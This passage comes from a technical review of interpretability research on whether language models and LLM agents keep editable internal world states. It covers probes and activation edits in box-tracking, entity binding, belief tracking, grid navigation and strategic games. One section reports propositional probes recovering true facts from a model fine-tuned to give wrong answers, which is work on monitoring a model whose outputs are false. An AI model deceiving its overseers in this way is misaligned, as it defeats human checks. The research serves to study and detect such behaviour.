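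For the altered game above, a convincing edit would start in the middle layers and use a strength fixed in advance. After F3, with no further editing, the network should predict C2 and G2, stop predicting C5, D6, E6 and F4, and still predict D2, E2 and F2. A random edit of the same size, or an edit to a different disc, should not have this effect.

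## Whether general language models hold a state that can be edited

Othello-GPT always has to predict legal moves, but a general language model usually can't predict which facts in a text a later question will be about. It might perform just as well by leaving the facts where they are and retrieving them when needed. There would then be no single record of the current situation to edit.

Tang and colleagues tested this possibility on three general models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, with 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

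### Seven boxes and one question

They adapted Kim and Schuster's task, in which objects move between seven numbered boxes. A text might start with a key in Box 0, a lamp in Box 1 and a jar in Box 2. Then a coin goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2 and the key moves to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and a full answer lists the lamp, the coin and the key.

If a model keeps a running record, its activations at the last word should show where every object is, including objects in boxes not named in the question. The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at that word. Each global probe predicts which box, if any, holds a particular object. Each local probe predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the question. The scores count only objects mentioned in the text.

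In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy (guessing gives about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). Other probes showed that the model represents which objects the text has mentioned but doesn't group them by box. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information when the question arrives.

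The models seem to process all the changes to the relevant box in parallel. If they applied the changes one at a time, layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no such order.

The evidence against a running record is less complete for the middle of the text. A model could store a box's new contents at the box number in each phrase that changes them. Probes at those positions were right only 13% of the time for CodeLlama and 15% for Llama when they predicted that an object was present. But these probes read only the last layer, and the researchers later found a signal that was strongest in the early layers.

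The researchers also probed the models on a form of the task that the models did badly. With no worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama gave exactly the right contents in 5.1% of cases after one change to the box, and Llama in 28.8%. With two examples, Llama reached 91.3%. A model that does the task well might do it differently. This objection applies less to the layer-by-layer test because that test used only texts for which the model had answered correctly.

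### The remove tag

Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal phrase to find out how the models handle removals. The phrase made the removed object a less likely next word relative to the other objects, even when the object was removed from a box that the question didn't ask about. The models seem to follow a crude rule of avoiding naming any object that has been removed. This rule causes no errors in the original task, where no two boxes hold the same kind of object.

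The researchers call the signal behind this rule a remove tag. They trained probes to sort each object-box pair into "never there", "there" and "removed". In CodeLlama, the probes detected the tag most clearly around layers 5 to 10, at both the object's name and the box number.

They then erased it by subtracting the part of the activation along the probe's directions. They made this edit one layer at a time in 100 texts that the model had answered correctly. A successful edit makes the model name the removed object again while still naming the others in the box.

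Erasing the tag at the object's name in the early layers brought the object back, but erasing it at the box number did not. So the model relies on the tag that marks the object as gone and not on the one that could show which box it was removed from, although a probe can read both. The model does tie additions to a box, because erasing the "there" signal at the box number made it leave out a newly added object.

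### Three predicted failures

A tag that discourages the model from naming an object should cause errors whenever the object is still part of the answer. Tang and colleagues predicted three such cases and wrote 300 texts for each:

- **Wrong box.** The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3.
- **Two of a kind.** Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one. The question is about the other box.
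- **Put back.** The text removes a peach from one box and then puts it in another. The question is about the second box.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and how many of those failures the researchers fixed by erasing the tag at the object's name, using whichever layer worked best.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B, failed | Llama-3.1-70B, failed | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
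|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two of a kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first case is debatable, since a person might assume the writer had the wrong box in mind and take the hat out of Box 3. The second is less ambiguous, because removing one pill doesn't affect the other. In the second case, the edit fixed about three-quarters of the failures in both models. If it caused no new failures, it would cut CodeLlama's failure rate from 56% to about 15%, and Llama's from 27% to about 7%.

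The edit repaired far fewer of CodeLlama's failures in the third case. Tang and colleagues explain that the model also has to work out that the peach was put back after being taken out, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order. Llama failed on only about three of the 300 texts, so its 50% repair rate means very little, but its near-perfect score shows that at least one of these weaknesses can almost disappear in a larger model. Both models are well behind current ones, so the failure rates may not carry over.

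The edit also brings back objects that really are gone, so it isn't a general remedy. To use it correctly, someone would have to know in advance which removals mislead the model.

### A second explanation for the drained beaker

The remove tag makes Kim and Schuster's objection to the drained-beaker experiment more plausible. The vectors that Li, Nye and Andreas patched might have carried only a tag marking the beaker as one to avoid, rather than its updated contents.

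This is an inference from two separate experiments, because Tang and colleagues didn't study BART or T5. The tag would also have to work a little differently in those models. In the box task, the tag is in the removal phrase, but the encoders of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so they could attach it to the words that introduce the beaker.

One could test this with a beaker version of the example in which the peach goes back. Suppose the source text says that beaker 2 is drained and then 1 unit of blue is poured into it. If the patch transfers the beaker's contents, the decoder should treat draining 1 unit from beaker 2 as possible. If it transfers a tag like CodeLlama's, the decoder should often still avoid the beaker.

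### Labels that link people to places

Even without a running record, a model must track which facts belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked for Bob's city, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does this with binding IDs, which are labels that it adds to the activations for both members of a pair:

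activation for the kth person = f(person) + b(k)
activation for the kth country = g(country) + c(k)

The functions f and g give vectors for the content, while b(k) and c(k) depend only on the pair's index k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over many texts, so that the specific names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activation for the first country and subtracted it from the activation for the second, which should swap the labels. They did the same with the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still preferred the answer that fit the text.

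| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same size, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two possible answers, so a score near zero means the model almost always preferred the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairing, so general damage from the edit cannot explain the low score.

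This edit also avoids the objection that an edit may write the answer directly, because the word "Bangkok" is not in the text and the added vector contains nothing about Thailand. After the edit, the model has to find the country that now matches Alice and then its capital.

The labels partly carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from other tasks. The model scored 0.80 with labels from a task about fruit and 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the original task's own labels and 0.31 with random vectors. The edits worked better in larger models.

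However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model uses a mechanism other than binding IDs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) criticises some of the earlier evidence on how models use position to link facts for coming only from narrow settings. Tang and colleagues cite later work suggesting that models combine at least three binding mechanisms.

### Reading whole facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for the part of the activation that holds these labels in Tulu-2-13B. They first moved both labels to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they shifted the activations for a person and a country in directions x and y, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). The matrix of second derivatives

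H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

shows which pairs of directions restore the link.

When the researchers swapped only the 50 most important of 5,120 dimensions between two people at every layer, the model swapped the two people's countries and still gave the right country for a third person in the text. The edit also worked for the third person's label, although the researchers had computed H from texts with only two people.

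They then used the labels to read whole facts from the activations. One probe finds names, and others find countries, foods and occupations. They matched each country, food or occupation to the name with the most similar label. Each text contains six facts, and these propositional probes got all six right in 97% of texts written from a template and 55% of short stories. Asking the model directly got all six right in 93% of the short stories.

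The probes were much more accurate than the model's answers when something misled the model. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, the model's answers were all correct for only 7% of texts, while the probes were fully correct for 98%. This gap is not very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to avoid it consistently.

A harder test used a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The researchers scored how much the recovered facts overlapped with the true facts, where 1 is perfect. The model's answers scored 0.00 and the probes scored 0.68.

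These results show that a model can represent a situation correctly and still answer wrongly. They don't show what an edit would do in such cases, because Feng and colleagues edited the labels only in ordinary texts.

The propositional-probe results are also compatible with what Tang and colleagues found. The propositional probes collect facts from many positions in texts where nothing changes, while the global probes looked for all the facts at the last word. Together, the two studies suggest that general models store separate facts at particular words and retrieve them when a question requires them. Researchers can edit these stored facts, but editing one doesn't update a shared representation of the world.

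### An answer that fits neither story

A model that stores information also needs a way to retrieve the right piece. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this retrieval in stories about what people believe.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and the right answer is coffee. In a second story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers ran the model on both stories and replaced the activation at the last position in the first run with the one from the second. They repeated this at every layer, using 80 pairs of stories.

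When Prakash and colleagues patched any layer from 34 to 52, the answer changed from coffee to beer, which is wrong for both stories. According to them, the activation at that depth holds a pointer, something like "the first drink mentioned", and doesn't yet contain the name of a drink. The pointer refers to tea in the second story but beer in the first. When they patched layers after 56, the answer was tea in every case, because by then the model had already looked up the word.

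This is strong evidence for a lookup. If the patch had simply transferred an answer, the model would have said tea at every depth where the patch worked. If it had only caused confusion, nothing would explain why the model said beer so consistently.

The researchers also edited what one character, Bob, could see, and this changed what the model inferred about his belief. Normally the model answers "unknown" when asked what Bob believes about a drink he never saw. They took activations from a version in which Bob could watch Carla and patched them into a version in which he couldn't. The model then named the drink.

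Whether this edit worked depended on which words they patched and at which layer. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer words worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. Prakash and colleagues attribute the failure of the single patches to a mismatch between two copies of the same label, one in the sentence and one in the question. Someone who patched only the visibility sentence at layer 27 might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use that sentence.

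The experiments used short stories with two characters and two objects, and included only those the model answered correctly. The results show how the model can solve the task, but may not explain its mistakes.

### Tracking shuffles

Other research suggests that a transformer can compute a changing state without going through each stage in turn. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned models such as Pythia-160M to report the order of three or five objects after each of a series of shuffles. Every answer depends on the combined effect of all the shuffles so far, whereas in the box task the object names stay the same and a model can copy them from the text.

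The researchers changed the first shuffle, which changes the final order. They then restored one layer's original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. If the model returned to the original answer, the effect of the first shuffle had not yet reached later positions.

The stretch they had to restore grew roughly exponentially with depth. This fits a method that merges neighbouring shuffles and then merges the results:

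a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model worked through the shuffles one at a time.

This is a problem for editing, because changing an accurate record of the state may affect only one answer. In an idealised version of the method with eight shuffles, position 8 gets the combined effect of shuffles 1 to 4 from position 4, the effect of 5 and 6 from position 6, and the effect of 7 from position 7. Position 7 also computes the order of the objects after seven shuffles, but position 8 never uses it. Editing that order would therefore change the answer at position 7 but not the answer at position 8.

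Some models used a different method. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct order by merging. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, and the order of the training data could determine which one a model learned. An edit designed for one network may therefore fail in another with the same design and training data.

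Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use these methods for ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no comparable build-up across layers in the box task. They suspect this is because the answers are already in the text, so the model has less need to compute intermediate states.

### Pretrained models that learn Othello

Another way to connect the Othello results to general models is to teach Othello to a language model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) did this with seven models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, with or without pretraining on ordinary text. Pretraining often slowed learning. With 20,000 random games, six of the seven models made more errors with pretraining than without it.

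The researchers also tested whether different models represent the game in similar ways. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the results matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes provided.

However, the study included no edits to activations, so it doesn't show whether the predictions depend on an internal representation of the board. The models compared had no pretraining and had seen only 20,000 games. On random games, 24% to 38% of such models' top predictions were illegal. The activations also came from the last layer, where two networks could look alike because they predict similar moves. Repeating the disc edits on the fully trained, pretrained models would be much more informative.

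### States written out in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes "Box 1 now holds the lamp and the coin" keeps a running record in the text, whether or not it also keeps one in its activations. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out steps helps because the signal at the box number fades as the text gets longer, and the steps shorten the span of text over which that signal has to last.

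But the written record may not determine the answer. Mouseli and Moayedi cite evidence that meaningless filler can sometimes replace the content of the reasoning, and that researchers can sometimes read a model's answer from its activations before the reasoning begins.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers run a model with and without written reasoning, then patch activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning text. They measure

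drop = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after the patch))

and compare it with the drop from patching the same number of other positions at random. The comparison is essential because the formula turns every negative value into zero, so even random fluctuations would produce a positive average. A drop larger than the control's would show that the answer relies on those activations, though not that it relies on the particular state they describe.

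*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an intervention succeeds only if the model switches to the known target answer for that intervention. For example, if an edit changes a count of coins from three to four, the total should rise by exactly one. This standard is closer to that of the Othello experiments, where an edit had to produce the legal moves of a particular board.

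Researchers have also edited intermediate states that don't appear in a model's output. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied a network that passes its activations through the same four layers six times to follow chains of ten relations, such as from a person to their teacher, then to the teacher's employer. The researchers used a second chain with a different starting point but the same remaining relations, and copied its activation for an intermediate link into the original chain. The links soon after that point changed to match the second chain.

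The change could spread across several links in one pass through the layers, but how far it spread depended on where the researchers made the edit. They tested only one trained network, so the result shows that a model can reason through an editable intermediate state, but not how common this is.

Unlike these chains, a model's written reasoning can go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi test what happens when the situation changes but the model keeps its earlier reasoning. They also swap or alter the reasoning while holding the history of events fixed. The model then has two accounts of the same situation, the history and the reasoning, and changing only one can show which its next action follows.

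## Whether edits change what language model agents do

A language model acts as an agent when it repeatedly observes an environment and takes actions in it. In the file-system task, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a different history, and the model's next action followed that reasoning. Across 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, the model never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file was actually unlocked. Switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

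Changing only the statements about the lock within the reasoning altered the move in just one pair. The action therefore seems to depend more on the reasoning's conclusion about what to do than on the state it records. In a related test, when an accurate table of every lock replaced the reasoning, 32% of the model's attempts to move or delete a file still targeted a locked one, compared with 49% with neither table nor reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. An agent can act badly even when it is given the correct state, which makes the result of an edit harder to interpret than in Othello.

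### What each view predicts

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal behind the door. The key is to the agent's left and the door is to its right. It doesn't have the key yet, so it should go left. A researcher then edits the agent's internal world state to "has the key".

If the agent uses an internal representation of the world to choose its actions, it should now go right, and its later moves should also fit having the key. If it relies on separate rules with no shared state, the edit should work in some positions and fail in others, depending on which rules use the edited activations.

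As in the bridge example, an agent with a direct policy would pass this test as easily as one that predicts consequences. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to edit what an action leads to, such as by making the door open onto a dead end.

### A map decoded from activations

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model sees the whole grid as text, reasons about it and moves one step at a time towards a goal.

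Their probe takes an activation from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it classified 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map shows walls poorly, but it places the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

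The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map and on the true grid. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

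One reason to doubt this is that two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even an arbitrary wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly displaced map. Another is that 61.1% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid in the largest grids, and 86.6% in the smallest. In those cases, the probe may have misread the position of the agent or the goal.

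A successful edit is stronger evidence that an agent uses its internal map than agreement between its moves and the decoded map, because the moves and the decoded map both derive from the same text. The best moves on an imprecise copy of a grid are mostly the same as those on the grid itself, so an agent that reread the text before every move, and never used the activations the probe reads, would still agree with the map most of the time. An edit tests whether the agent relies on those activations or on the text by moving the goal in the activations but not in the text.

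Arghal and colleagues edited activations but not the decoded map. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids with the agent or the goal in different places, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They then patched activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs, whether they patched the grid's tokens or the positions where the probes read the map. Patching all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the action, did change it. In 144 control runs where the best move should have stayed the same, the action never changed.

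The successful patches provide little evidence about the map, because replacing every layer at the grid's tokens amounts to giving the model a different grid to read, and replacing every layer just before the action also replaces the answer. The failed patches aren't strong evidence either. The researchers patched only three layers individually, and a model patched after it has reasoned can still read its reasoning about the original grid.

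Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Agents often keep moving in one direction, so a baseline that guessed common sequences would be harder to beat. Still, the activations contain some information about later moves. Unlike Bush and colleagues in Sokoban, they didn't edit these plans.

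Some of the agent's behaviour looks more like habit than choice based on consequences. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### Measuring the gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues put the same model in a fixed 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, and analysed 3,194 decisions. The model also failed to act on information it had in this setting.

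They used probes to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Combining these estimates gives a probability q(s) for each possible state s. They also needed to know what the agent was trying to reach, so they fitted a value g to each state that made the agent's actual moves look as much as possible like moves to more valuable states. The belief-action gap is

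R = maxₐ Σ q(s) g(s, a) − Σ q(s) g(s, a*)

where g(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from s, and a* is the action the agent took. In their worked example, the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although going up would be worth 3.95. The gap is 1.48. It would be zero if the agent had taken the best action given its estimated beliefs.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These figures measure how much value the agent gave up, not how often its beliefs and actions disagreed. The gap shrank after reasoning even though the probes' accuracy at reading the exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

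The measure has a serious weakness because the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. With values this inaccurate, even an agent that always acted on its beliefs would appear to have a gap. Some of the improvement may also be an artefact, because spreading probability over more states tends to average out the differences between actions.

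Direct questions provide simpler evidence. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported the wall when asked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In 161 cases its preferred move changed from optimal to suboptimal, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions about its current state correctly throughout. But they asked these questions in separate runs, and a model that retrieves facts on demand might not have retrieved them when it chose its move.

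### Steering the agent's next move

Okcu and colleagues redirected the agent by changing its reasoning text. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct changed its preference in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence still changed its preference 62.5% of the time. However, the sentence named a move, so it gave the model an answer rather than a new fact about the grid.

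They then edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A nonlinear readout at this site predicted how strongly the model favoured one move over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The length of the reasoning alone gave 0.64. The edits were much less successful than the readout:

| Edit | Reached the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% |
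| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of each activation with that from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all activations in the window, at the best layer | 20.8% |

The contrast is less surprising because the readout predicts how committed the model is to a move, not which move. Replacing the whole window also left the rest of the reasoning in place, typically more than a thousand tokens that pointed to the original move. Okcu and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out that the model uses the represented information causally. They had no direction known to steer this model, so they couldn't check that their method would work with the right target.

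None of these edits changed the representation of where the agent was or whether it had the key. They therefore don't test whether the agent's choices depend on a represented world, and their results could be consistent with all the views.

### Finding a state that the action uses

Mouseli and Moayedi patched along directions that encode the state and found that editing the direction that is easiest to read can have little effect. One of their probes classified files as locked or unlocked almost perfectly, but patching along its direction recovered at most 2% of the lock's normal effect on the model's answer to a question about the lock. Patching along the average difference between locked and unlocked histories recovered most of that effect.

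Even this better direction hardly affected what the agent did. Patching it at the last token before the command recovered at most 2% of the lock's effect on the probability of moving the file. A direction estimated from the commands recovered most of what a full patch achieved at the same token. An edit that changes a model's answer about the world may therefore not change its actions.

*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar failure in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. In 100 examples, the researchers swapped the target and patched the resulting activations into the original run at one layer. The patch moved the robot's action towards the one for the new target in only 37% of cases. The researchers describe this as a preliminary check and don't conclude that the model ignores the representation.

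Such edits can work when researchers know where a model keeps its state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to track a puzzle with eight possible states and write down the state after each move. They then changed the activation at one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute from rather than an answer.

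In one version, the edit also lasted. When the model wrote its own sequence of states, it followed the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. An agent that represents its world should do the same after an edit to its key or position. But the puzzle has no goal, so the model never has to choose a move, and its training gave it a fixed place to store the state.

Shih and colleagues found that a common steering method produced the right next state in 64.3% of new cases, although most of the change it made to the activation lay outside the part that held the state. So when an agent acts as intended after a steering edit, the edit may still not have changed the agent's represented state as intended.

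### Editing what an action would bring

In a game where two players move simultaneously, the outcome of each action depends on what the opponent does. A belief about the opponent is therefore also a belief about consequences. Suppose action A pays 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always pays 5. If p is the probability that the opponent plays A, action A is worth

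8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

and a player who compares outcomes should switch from B to A when p rises above 0.5. Editing the represented p resembles changing the chance of a flood in the bridge example.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests such edits by adding a probe's direction for a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials of two-action games with random payoffs (chance is 50%), the edit moved the model's choices closer to those it made against an opponent who actually played that strategy. For gpt-oss-20b in a simplified poker game, the figure was about 50%. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable effect outside these games. Strengthening a belief the model had not acted on shifted its scores towards the matching answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

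These small shifts in the right direction are roughly what a patchwork of rules would produce. The 70% figure doesn't measure whether the models switch actions where the payoffs are equal, but other evidence from the same games suggests that they don't compare outcomes consistently. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more if it had chosen the best reply to the belief decoded from its activations. The models also favoured whichever action was labelled "A". In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

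In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) directly edited models' internal representations of the values of actions. They studied three models, including gpt-oss-20b, in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent sees only neighbouring cells, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the grid, an action's value depends on how far it leaves the agent from the goal, given what the agent has seen so far. In the shop, an action's value is the average reward from 40 simulated continuations.

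In 34% to 58% of grid states and 40% to 44% of shop states, linear probes picked the better action and the model didn't. The grid probes were correct about 98% of the time or more, so the grid figures are close to the models' own error rates. As in the file-system task, pushing the models' activations along the probes' directions had little effect.

Luo and colleagues then derived a different edit from natural changes in value. For the grid, they compared observations that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and recorded the change in the action values, Δv, and in the activation, Δh. They fitted a matrix B so that

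Δh ≈ BΔv

and added Bδv to the activation to produce a desired change δv. For the shop, they fitted B to differences between pairs of products. These edits shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. When the probe chose which action to favour and the edit pushed the model towards it, the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to editing the reasons for an agent's choice, and the better rewards show that the decoded values were useful. But a blocked cell changes both what a move is worth and how likely the model is to make it, and B captures both changes. A direct policy is also more likely to make some moves than others, so it could respond to the same edit without predicting anything. The edit had a greater effect in later layers, where the model is closer to producing its action, which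 makes this explanation more plausible. In the bridge example, this would mean making the traveller keener to go round without changing what the traveller expects to find on the far bank.
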